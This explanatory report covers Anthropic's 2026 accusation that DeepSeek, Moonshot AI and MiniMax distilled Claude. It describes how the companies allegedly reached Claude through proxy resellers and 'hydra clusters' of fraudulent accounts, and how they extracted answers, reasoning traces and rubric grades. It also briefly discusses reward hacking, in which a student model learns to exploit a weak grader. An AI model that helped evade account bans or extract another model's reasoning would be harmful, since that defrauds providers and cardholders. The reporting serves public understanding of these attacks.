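# Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax distilled Claude through fake accounts

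## The accusation and the background to it

On 23 February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of covertly using its model Claude to train their own models. It made the accusation in a post on its website, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). By Anthropic's count, the three companies ran more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's reply. A fraudulent account is one opened with a false identity or payment method, or to hide the user's location.

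Anthropic is a San Francisco company with heavy backing from Amazon, and it presents itself as focused on safety. It was valued at $380 billion at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic slams Chinese AI firms for harvesting data from its Claude chatbot* (2026). Claude is its family of large language models. People use Claude through a chat window, and other programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API).

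Anthropic alleges that the three companies broke two of its rules. Its terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers, and its regional restrictions bar companies that are in China or Chinese-owned from using Claude. A company can break either rule without breaking the other. For example, a Shanghai travel agency that had Claude draft its brochures would break only the second. Both rules are conditions that Anthropic sets for its customers, so breaking them is not automatically illegal.

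The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three developers it named. It used the same post to defend US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Besides whatever it found in its logs, the company had commercial and political reasons to publish.

### The three companies

The three companies were quite different businesses, but all had models in the top 15 on the leaderboard of the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, according to TechInformed's report on the accusation.

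DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, is the best known abroad of the three companies. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 and still runs it, and the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owns it. It has about 400 employees. Its reasoning model R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and within a week the DeepSeek app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. R1 and V3, the general-purpose model it was built on, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. In February 2026 DeepSeek had no outside investors. Liang funded it with his own money until a $7.4 billion funding round that June, The Information (2026) reported.

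Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. In July 2025 it released the trillion-parameter K2 and shifted its attention to coding and agents, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI Gets More Into Agents With New Model* (2026). (An agent is a model that plans and carries out many steps of a job, using tools such as a code editor or a browser.) Moonshot released an upgrade, K2.5, again with downloadable weights, on 27 January 2026, just under four weeks before Anthropic's post. The company was still private. It had reportedly closed a $500 million funding round in December and was raising more at a valuation of $4.8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026).

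MiniMax, based in Shanghai, had been listed for six weeks. It raised $619 million in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, and its shares rose 109 percent that day, according to AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026). Its products include the language model M2, the video generator Hailuo and the chat app Talkie. Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts* lists open-source text models among them. MiniMax reported in its listing document that it had served more than 212 million individual users to date and earned 73.1 percent of its revenue outside mainland China.

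MiniMax also had a net loss of $512 million on revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Cloud computing for training alone cost 266.5 percent of revenue over those months, or roughly $142 million. These losses would give MiniMax a motive to find a cheaper way to build a better model, but they are not evidence that it distilled Claude.

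### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher.

Suppose a developer asks the teacher for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The teacher writes code that also handles repeated numbers and lists too short to have a second-largest, and adds a sentence on why those cases matter. The developer stores the question and answer as a pair. In training, the student receives the question and predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When the student gives the teacher's next token a low probability, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the student's parameters to raise it. One pair has almost no effect, but a few hundred thousand pairs about programming can change how the student writes code in general, including for problems nobody gave the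 teacher.

This procedure, called supervised fine-tuning, is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, it lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all the tokens, which is small when the student assigns the teacher's answer a high probability. The formula is the same whoever wrote the answer, so instead of paying programmers to write examples, a company can use a strong model that writes them in seconds.

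Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In the original version, a student model learned to copy all the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to the possible answers. Given a photograph of a dog, the teacher might assign 90 percent to "dog", 9 percent to "wolf" and 1 percent to "cat", and the student would learn that dogs look more like wolves than like cats. Customers of commercial chatbots usually get only the text, not the probabilities. What people now call distillation is therefore often, in Toner's description, just a way to make synthetic training data, in which a developer prompts one model and trains another on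 its outputs.

In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task without an example answer and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For the list function, a short program can produce the score by running the student's code on a few test lists. Harder tasks need a more capable grader. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), contrasts checking that 1 + 2 = 3, which takes little ability, with checking that a student has moved an entire codebase into another programming language and kept every interconnected feature working. A model that does such grading is called a reward model. Some developers use somebody else's stronger model as the grader, so they train on its judgements instead of its answers, and people call that distillation too. Seetharaman and Arámburo, writing for Reuters, defined distillation as an established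 model evaluating the answers of a newer one.

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step working it writes before the final answer. For the list function, the trace might start with a plan to sort the list and take the second item, then point out that a repeated maximum would give the wrong result, and end with a plan to remove duplicates before sorting. The finished code shows only the last of these steps, so a student trained on the trace also gets an example of the method, including the mistake and its correction. CNAS notes that many US developers hide their models' traces for this reason.

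Distillation does not copy the teacher model itself. The teacher's weights, a file that Toner puts at several terabytes for a leading model, stay on its owner's servers. The student's developer still needs a model to start from and the chips and expertise to train it, but the teacher's answers can speed up or replace some of the steps.

AI companies routinely distil their own models, because a small model is cheaper to run and responds faster than the large one it learned from. Google distils its fast, low-cost Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller versions that it released openly, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom models by distillation. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation techniques for its open model Olmo 3. Academics also distil commercial models for research,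 which Toner describes as largely accepted so long as they are not building a commercial competitor.

Anthropic acknowledged this in its post, calling distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". It objects to what it calls illicit distillation, which a competitor carries out covertly, on a large scale and without the owner's permission. CNAS uses a narrower term, "adversarial distillation", for unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary, or of companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. That definition would exclude the American start-up imagined above, whatever it extracted. Both terms depend on who is distilling and whether they have permission, since the training procedure is the same in every case.

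### Why Claude was not for sale in China

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China and gives national security as the reason. Companies in Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot buy it either. OpenAI also keeps ChatGPT out of China, though some people there use VPNs to reach both products, as RTÉ reported.

For a long time, a Chinese company could get around the rule by setting up a subsidiary in another country and having it open the account. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this gap on 4 September 2025. The revised terms bar any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates, including any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from such places. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North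 Korea* reports that no major US AI company had adopted such a rule before.

Anthropic argued that companies under Chinese control face laws that can oblige them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It wrote that such companies might use Claude to build applications that end up serving the military and the intelligence services, or to advance their own AI development "through techniques like distillation". Anthropic published this more than five months before the accusation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling publicly for technological sanctions on China, particularly since DeepSeek's breakthrough.

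Under the ban, Chinese AI developers had no authorised way to use Claude for any purpose after September 2025. Developers everywhere test their models against their rivals', but an engineer at Moonshot who wanted to compare Kimi with Claude on a set of coding problems would have needed a disguised account or a proxy service. A proxy service is a reseller that passes customers' requests through its own accounts. The use of a disguised, or "fraudulent", account therefore shows on its own a breach of the regional rule. To show distillation, Anthropic needed evidence of what users requested through the accounts and how much.

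### Earlier accusations

DeepSeek had faced a similar complaint a year before Anthropic made its accusation. Soon after R1 appeared in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). David Sacks, the White House's lead official on AI, told Fox News in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Accounts differ on what the two companies themselves claimed at the time. Bloomberg described an investigation into an unresolved question, whereas FDD, another Washington think tank, wrote in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that both companies had claimed outright that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on ChatGPT.

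In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek, which judged it "highly likely" that the company had used unlawful distillation to create R1 from OpenAI models. Mahmood (2026) cites that finding in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to the same committee on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He adds that V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT, and takes this as a sign of how heavily DeepSeek had distilled. This is weak evidence on its own, because transcripts of ChatGPT conversations are common on the web, and a model trained on scraped pages can pick up the name without its developer ever sending OpenAI a request.

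OpenAI raised the subject again on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the select committee entitled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". The memo accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American laboratories. OpenAI told the committee that an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically. OpenAI also pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers.

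In the memo, OpenAI went beyond DeepSeek and reported behaviour consistent with illicit distillation from several large Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and occasional activity from Russia. By Mahmood's summary, OpenAI believed that the distillers were now using its models to filter training data and stand in for human feedback, as well as to write answers. It warned that safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm, often disappear when a developer copies capabilities this way, and named biology and chemistry as the areas of concern. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, answered the same day that this was the Chinese Communist Party's playbook: "steal, copy, and kill".

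Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), also published on that date, covered what Google calls model extraction attacks or distillation attacks, in which someone uses ordinary access to a model to gather material for training another. The main case was a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the summary users normally see. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the attackers were trying to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected Gemini's reasoning traces.

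Google attributed the extraction attempts it had seen to researchers and private companies around the world, and it did not identify a firm or country behind the large campaign. Toner later told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation attacks by Chinese firms, and Mahmood told the House much the same, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies. CNAS notes in its introduction that Google had not explicitly identified particular actors.

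Anthropic's post came eleven days after the other two. It named three companies and gave an exchange count for each. It attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, which had attracted little attention in this argument until then. DeepSeek, which had been at the centre of OpenAI's complaints for a year, accounted for a little over 150,000, or about one percent.

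## How the companies reached Claude: fake accounts and resellers

The three companies could not open accounts in their own names, so, according to Anthropic, they used commercial proxy services, which Chinese developers call transfer stations (中转站). Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), described the same arrangement that September in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation of American models.

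### The path of a request

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese AI company wants Claude's solutions to 50,000 programming problems. The engineer's program sends each problem to the proxy service's server, which is outside China. The server picks an account from the pool the operator controls and forwards the problem as if that account's holder had written it. Some requests go straight to Anthropic's API, and others go through one of the large cloud platforms that also sell Claude, which puts another company between Anthropic and the user. Claude's solution comes back the same way, and the engineer's program stores it beside the problem as a training example.

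Anthropic sees an account and the address of a server in, for instance, Singapore, while the proxy operator sees everything and can keep a copy of the problem and the solution.

The three agencies say Chinese companies also used aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one connection and automatically obscure details about the user. To save money, the agencies say, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

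### Hydra clusters

An account that sent all 50,000 problems would be easy to notice, and banning it would end the job. Proxy services therefore spread requests over many accounts on Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms, and replace the accounts that Anthropic bans. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters", after the serpent in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Some account suppliers replace a banned account within 24 hours, according to 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a column for ZDNet Korea that draws on reporting by The Information.

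Spreading requests across many accounts also makes each account look less busy. In a later campaign, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is between five and six a day per account, fewer than many programmers send in a morning. The February totals average about 670 exchanges per account, over a period that Anthropic did not specify. Moonshot's accounts were much busier than that, since Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to only hundreds of accounts. Nearly all of the 24,000 accounts must therefore have served DeepSeek or MiniMax.

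The operator of the largest network in the February post ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic did not say which of the three companies used this network, or how many of its accounts are among the 24,000 attributed to them. If all of them are, one reseller supplied more than four-fifths of the total. But many of the 20,000 may have carried only other customers' requests, and would then not belong in that total.

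### Who else buys from the resellers

In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that Anthropic misread the market. She says both Anthropic and the White House treated proxies as a tool that a few Chinese laboratories had designed to extract American models, when proxies are a much larger trade, conducted openly on Taobao, Telegram and GitHub. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, which did call the services commercial and mention their other customers. But it mentioned those customers only as cover for distillation, and Qian found professors, students, hobbyists and salaried programmers who just wanted to use Claude.

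Other reporting supports her. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Osawa reported in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that big technology firms and startups use it too. Some don't need a reseller. Ant, the Chinese payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts that they reached through an intranet connected to its Singapore business, according to people cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*.

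Researchers often publish their code, which can show which reseller they used. From such code, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of American models used in 187 research papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where the official services are restricted. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the study came out.

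Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the trade. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an office building in Beijing's university district, who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar models. According to 안's summary, the article estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands of sellers.

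The security company Team Cymru counted servers instead. It confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later more than 80,000, as Markovic reported in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026). The relays were spread across 457 hosting networks, none with more than about 11 percent of the total. The number of servers doesn't show how many resellers there are, because one reseller can run hundreds of servers, and Qian notes that some developers have built private proxies to keep their data away from resellers. All these counts date from at least six months after Anthropic's accusation.

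### Why Claude is so cheap there

Resellers usually charge one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar, according to Qian. Customers can pay by WeChat or Alipay. Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing software, found that 40 of the 100 services it surveyed also took cryptocurrency (*How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models*, 2026).

Part of the discount comes from how cheaply resellers get Claude. They open accounts in bulk to collect the $5 credit Anthropic gives new users, or use educational and corporate discounts. They also split a $200-a-month subscription among many customers. The subscription has a flat price, and a heavy user can get far more from it than $200 would buy at the API's per-token rates.

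Some resellers also cheat their customers by selling one model under another's name. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, none of them Claude, at each of three services. They compared the answers with the known response patterns of various models, and 11 of the 24 offerings failed the identity check. At two of the services, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download free.

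In the same study, a resold "Gemini 2.5" scored 37 percent on a medical test on which Google's official version scored almost 84. Qian cites this as an example of swapping, but the model passed the identity check at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the real Gemini but cut back its reasoning to save money. Either practice would be a problem for a company buying answers to train on, because it would be paying for Claude and possibly teaching its model to imitate something worse.

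Even these savings do not explain the lowest prices, according to Qian. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers offer cheap access to attract customers, and make their profit from the records of customers' questions and Claude's answers.

### Whose traffic is whose

Suppose one of a reseller's accounts sends Claude 1,000 requests in a day, 400 from an AI company collecting training data and 600 from students and programmers. The account is fraudulent, but only the AI company's 400 exchanges are distillation. To count them, Anthropic has to separate them from the rest using their content and the technical details sent with them. In February, it did not explain how it had kept other customers' requests out of its count of 16 million exchanges.

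Anthropic's later threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), describes some real cases of account sharing. In one, investigators looked into an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. They found that the account was a reseller's relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of those customers had spent about an hour on the grant application.

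AI companies also share accounts with each other. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, Alibaba's requests moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool had also been passing on requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. So even if an investigator correctly traced one request to Alibaba, the next request from the same account could have come from another company.

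Outsiders can see even less. Team Cymru examined a cluster of 304 relays in the United States that more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to. Over eight days in late August 2026, those users uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen of the relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading 58 times as much as they downloaded. Markovic writes that the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the researchers could not read the requests, so they could not tell whether anyone was distilling Claude. Ordinary programming would also produce far more uploads than downloads, because a coding agent typically sends the model the conversation so far, including files it has read, at every step.

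The mixed market also limits what Anthropic can achieve by acting against particular AI companies. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, calls the distillation campaigns "just an offshoot" of the grey market. On that view, the resellers' other customers would keep them in business even if every AI company stopped buying.

### Stolen cards and keys

In February Anthropic said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and startups, and that it had since tightened verification for them. In its September report it added that proxy services use fake or stolen credit cards and stolen API keys. It had not mentioned theft in February. An API key works like a password that a program sends with each request, so anyone who has a company's key can use Claude on that company's account.

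Qian says it is difficult to verify how much of the supply is stolen. Team Cymru found that account sellers exploit promotional offers and "possibly" steal credentials. In a July 2026 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison lists stolen cards as an occasional source, alongside free trials and customer-service chatbots that companies have left unprotected (Willison, 2026). A reseller can route its customers' questions through such a chatbot at the expense of the company that owns it.

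Who bears the loss depends on the method. Anthropic bears the cost of free credits and overused subscriptions. If a card is stolen, the cardholder can usually dispute the charge, and Anthropic or the cloud platform that sold the access may then have to refund requests Claude has already answered. The owner of a stolen key is billed for someone else's requests and may not notice quickly. In a hacking case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic found that an intruder had used one company's stolen key for roughly three weeks. Anthropic has said that these frauds harm legitimate customers, but its descriptions of the distillation campaigns give no figure for the losses.

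### Buying saved transcripts

A company can also train on Claude's answers by buying conversations that other people have had with Claude. A reseller's records of a programming job can contain the customer's instructions and code, Claude's successive attempts, and the version that worked. Such records are more varied and realistic than 50,000 artificial problems would be. The buyer also needs no accounts that Anthropic could ban, and in Anthropic's logs the conversations look like those of the people who originally had them.

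Qian wrote in May 2026 that Chinese developers said this trade happened in at least some cases. She could not verify that resellers were systematically collecting and selling records, or who was buying them. She found several collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

In September, Anthropic said that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for facial recognition, had trained on transcripts of Claude conversations bought from outside data vendors. The conversations had taken place through other companies' apps or routing services, which logged and sold them. Anthropic also said that proxy operators often save exchanges without their users' knowledge or consent.

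안 treats this as the evidence that Qian lacked. The claim is more specific than hers, but Anthropic did not name the vendors, say how many transcripts SenseTime had bought or explain how it knew. SenseTime's engineers may have revealed the purchases themselves, since Anthropic says they used Claude to write the software that processed the data and to launch and monitor training runs.

The September report adds the allegation that MiniMax built its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax set up the service to collect users' exchanges with American models and train on them.

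The product list is weak evidence for that conclusion. Customers in China can buy Chinese models directly, so any reseller there might offer only American ones. The hidden ownership is more suggestive, because a company that only wanted to make money from reselling would have less reason to hide it. Still, the company might have been embarrassed to sell its rivals' products. Anthropic did not name the shell company, show how it had identified the owner, or report finding the service's transcripts in MiniMax's training data. 안, who repeats the allegation in his column, discloses that he is MiniMax's partner for entering the Korean market and says he does not know how it trains its models.

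## What each company asked Claude to do

For each company, Anthropic published the number of exchanges and a short list of the abilities it believed the company was targeting. It did not publish the actual requests, but it did write one example prompt to resemble them. It also did not say how many exchanges targeted each ability.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | Targets, according to Anthropic |
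|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading answers against rubrics; "censorship-safe" alternatives to sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer-use agents; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | Agentic coding; tool use and orchestration |

The counts add up to about 16.55 million, and the shares to 101 percent because of rounding. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, but Moonshot's must have averaged more than 3,400. If the companies did not share accounts, the DeepSeek and MiniMax accounts together averaged about 560. Exchanges also vary in size. One may be a grade of a few words, and another a single step in an hour-long programming job.

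Anthropic described two general purposes for such requests: collecting good answers to train on directly, and producing the tens of thousands of tasks needed for reinforcement learning. It said DeepSeek also had Claude produce scores.

### DeepSeek: written-out reasoning

Anthropic wrote that each campaign targeted Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", which it listed as agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. That description fits Moonshot and MiniMax better than DeepSeek, because Anthropic's list of DeepSeek's targets mentions neither tool use nor coding.

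In one technique, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. Suppose the question is what a £60 coat costs at 25 percent off, and the response is £45. Claude would write that a quarter of 60 is 15, and 60 minus 15 is 45. DeepSeek could then store the question, the steps and the answer as one example for supervised fine-tuning. The method can turn any collection of questions and correct answers into reasoning data.

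However, Claude reconstructs the steps when it already knows the answer, so they may leave out the wrong turns and corrections that a real reasoning trace contains.

### DeepSeek: Claude as a grader

No simple program can check whether medical advice is complete or an explanation is clear. To grade such answers, developers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A strong model can write the rubric, apply it, or both. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in a large medical and scientific set, and used those criteria to train smaller models. Anthropic described DeepSeek's requests as grading tasks, so Claude was at least applying rubrics.

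Suppose the question is "My bread did not rise. What went wrong?" The student model writes four answers, A to D. Claude receives the question, the answers and a rubric with four criteria, and decides whether each answer meets each criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names old or dead yeast as a possible cause | 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mentions temperature | 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
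| Explains how to test the yeast | 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| Claims that extra salt makes dough rise | −3 | no | no | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **0.9** | **0.7** | **0.2** | **0.6** |

The scores follow a formula from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). An answer earns the absolute weight of each desirable criterion it meets and each undesirable one it avoids. Its score is the sum of these divided by the total of all the absolute weights, here 10. Answer A earns 4 for the yeast, 2 for the temperature and 3 for avoiding the mistake about salt, so it scores 9 out of 10.

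The four scores average 0.6. Answer A is 0.3 above the average, B is 0.1 above it, C is 0.4 below it and D is equal to it. The training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters to make answers like A more likely, answers like B slightly more likely and answers like C less likely. D has almost no effect. This comparison within a group is the core of group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning in its next major model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Claude's sixteen yes-or-no judgements have changed what the student will say about bread, even though Claude wrote no answer for it to copy.

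A model trained with a poor grader can learn the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same small model separately with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had a panel of three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, check the results. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria that the weak grader had newly credited early in training, and 65 percent by the end. The small model was getting better at producing answers that the weak grader wrongly credited. With the stronger grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

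This explains why a company might want Claude as its grader, but it also suggests DeepSeek had alternatives. DeepSeek could have run the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on its own servers. That model agreed with the panel on about 92 percent of criteria, almost as often as OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5. Claude might have a larger advantage on harder material, such as long programming tasks.

The number of exchanges also limits what DeepSeek could have done. In the medical experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues went through a training set of 12,519 questions five times. At four answers per question and one exchange per answer, that would take about 250,000 exchanges, well over DeepSeek's total for all purposes. Smaller trials are cheap, though. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a 50-step training run that drew on a set of 402 prompts and cost about $12 in grading.

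Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought DeepSeek was experimenting. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he called it "extremely unlikely" that Claude had graded answers during a live training run, because DeepSeek's access was so spread out. In live training, the model being trained cannot continue until the scores arrive, so a banned account could stall the run. Anthropic's description makes live grading slightly more plausible, because Anthropic suggested that DeepSeek balanced its traffic across accounts partly to make the service faster and more reliable, which a live run would need.

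DeepSeek could also have saved Claude's grades and trained its own grader to imitate them. Lambert later suggested something similar in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, guessing that DeepSeek used the small number of samples to start off an internal model or run a small experiment. DeepSeek did build its own grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 used rubric-guided training data and a "Generative Reward Model" for tasks that are hard to verify. But the survey does not connect this to Claude, and it also reports rubric-like criteria in Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, so grading with rubrics does not by itself show that a company distilled another company's model.

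### DeepSeek: politically sensitive questions

Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. This could mean that Claude reworded the questions or that it wrote inoffensive answers to them. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

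DeepSeek could use inoffensive answers from Claude to train its own model to avoid sensitive questions. Suppose a user asks why a certain writer is in prison. Claude might write a polite reply that avoids the writer's case and offers to explain how Chinese courts are organised. DeepSeek would pair that reply with the question and use the pair for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. After enough such pairs, DeepSeek's model would change the subject smoothly where it might otherwise have answered frankly or bluntly refused.

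On the day of the accusation, the technology news site VentureBeat said these requests were likely to draw particular political attention. Unlike a request for computer code, a request to avoid discussing a dissident connects a commercial complaint with political control in China. American officials already worried that people who used open Chinese models would absorb Chinese political ideas, which Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* ranks among the US government's top concerns about those models. The requests also gave them an example of an American model apparently helping with Chinese censorship.

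Anthropic gave no separate count of these exchanges, but even if DeepSeek had used all of its exchanges for this, they would have made up less than one percent of the total. Lambert called them "minor stuff".

If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, the requests show that people at DeepSeek used Claude to work on how a model handles censored subjects. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so every Chinese developer has to do this work. The requests do not show that the government ordered it, or that DeepSeek put the results into a released model. They are also little evidence of Claude's special abilities, since many weaker models can write an evasive answer.

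Later research weakened the broader worry about censored models. Semafor reported that work by the company CTGT, which included distilling DeepSeek V4 Flash into a new model, showed the censorship could be undone.

### Moonshot: agents, screens and images

Moonshot's exchanges covered the widest range of abilities, including agentic work, in which Claude chooses actions and the customer's software carries them out. For example, if an engineer asks Claude to find the cheapest Friday train from Lyon to Turin and put it in a calendar, Claude replies with an instruction to search a timetable. The engineer's program runs the search and sends back the results. Claude then asks for the fares, and the exchange continues until the train is in the calendar.

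The program can save the goal, every action Claude chose and every result that came back. In supervised fine-tuning, the student model takes this record up to each of Claude's actions as input and learns to predict that action. It learns when to search again, when to stop and how to write the final answer.

Requests about data analysis can produce more conventional training examples that pair a question with a worked answer. The sample prompt in Anthropic's post tells Claude it is an expert data analyst and asks for conclusions backed by complete reasoning. Anthropic did not say whose requests the sample resembled, but Moonshot is the only one of the three companies for which it listed data analysis as a target.

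Computer use means operating a screen as a person would. The model receives a screenshot and replies with the next click or keystroke, so each exchange gives the developer a screenshot paired with an action. Requests about vision produce images paired with descriptions or answers. Anthropic's phrase "computer-use agent development" could also mean that Moonshot's engineers asked Claude to help write the software around such an agent. That would still break Anthropic's regional rule, but it would be distillation only if Moonshot then trained a model on Claude's replies.

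Anthropic said Moonshot later took a more targeted approach and tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. A record of actions shows that Claude opened a file, but may not show why. Lambert says that without reasoning taken directly from the model, the rest "would be very hard to train on". If so, an explanation that Claude makes up afterwards is a poor substitute. Anthropic did not say in February how many of the 3.4 million exchanges belonged to this phase, or whether Moonshot had obtained any genuine traces.

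Anthropic also did not say which Kimi model the exchanges were for. K2.5, which came out four weeks before the accusation, is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic gave no dates for Moonshot's campaign.

### MiniMax: programming in bulk

MiniMax made almost four times as many requests as Moonshot but focused on a narrower set of abilities: agentic coding and orchestration. In agentic coding, Claude reads a codebase, edits files, runs tests and tries again when they fail. Orchestration means deciding which tools or helper agents to use, in what order, and combining their results.

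Each step of such a job is normally a separate exchange, so the 13 million exchanges represent far fewer jobs. MiniMax reported that its model M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per problem on SWE-Bench Verified, a test made of real bugs in open-source software. There is no published figure for how many exchanges MiniMax's jobs took with Claude. If they averaged 50, the total would be 260,000 jobs. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could be nearly as many separate training examples, because Claude can grade an answer or write out some reasoning in one reply. MiniMax made about 87 times as many requests as DeepSeek but, on these assumptions, got less than twice as many examples, though much longer ones.

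Like Moonshot's, the records of these jobs could serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning. MiniMax could also have asked Claude to create tasks for reinforcement learning. For instance, Claude might add a bug to a working program and write tests that pass only when the bug is gone. The tests can then score the student's attempts to fix it. The student can attempt the same task many times, so one such exchange could be more useful than one saved answer.

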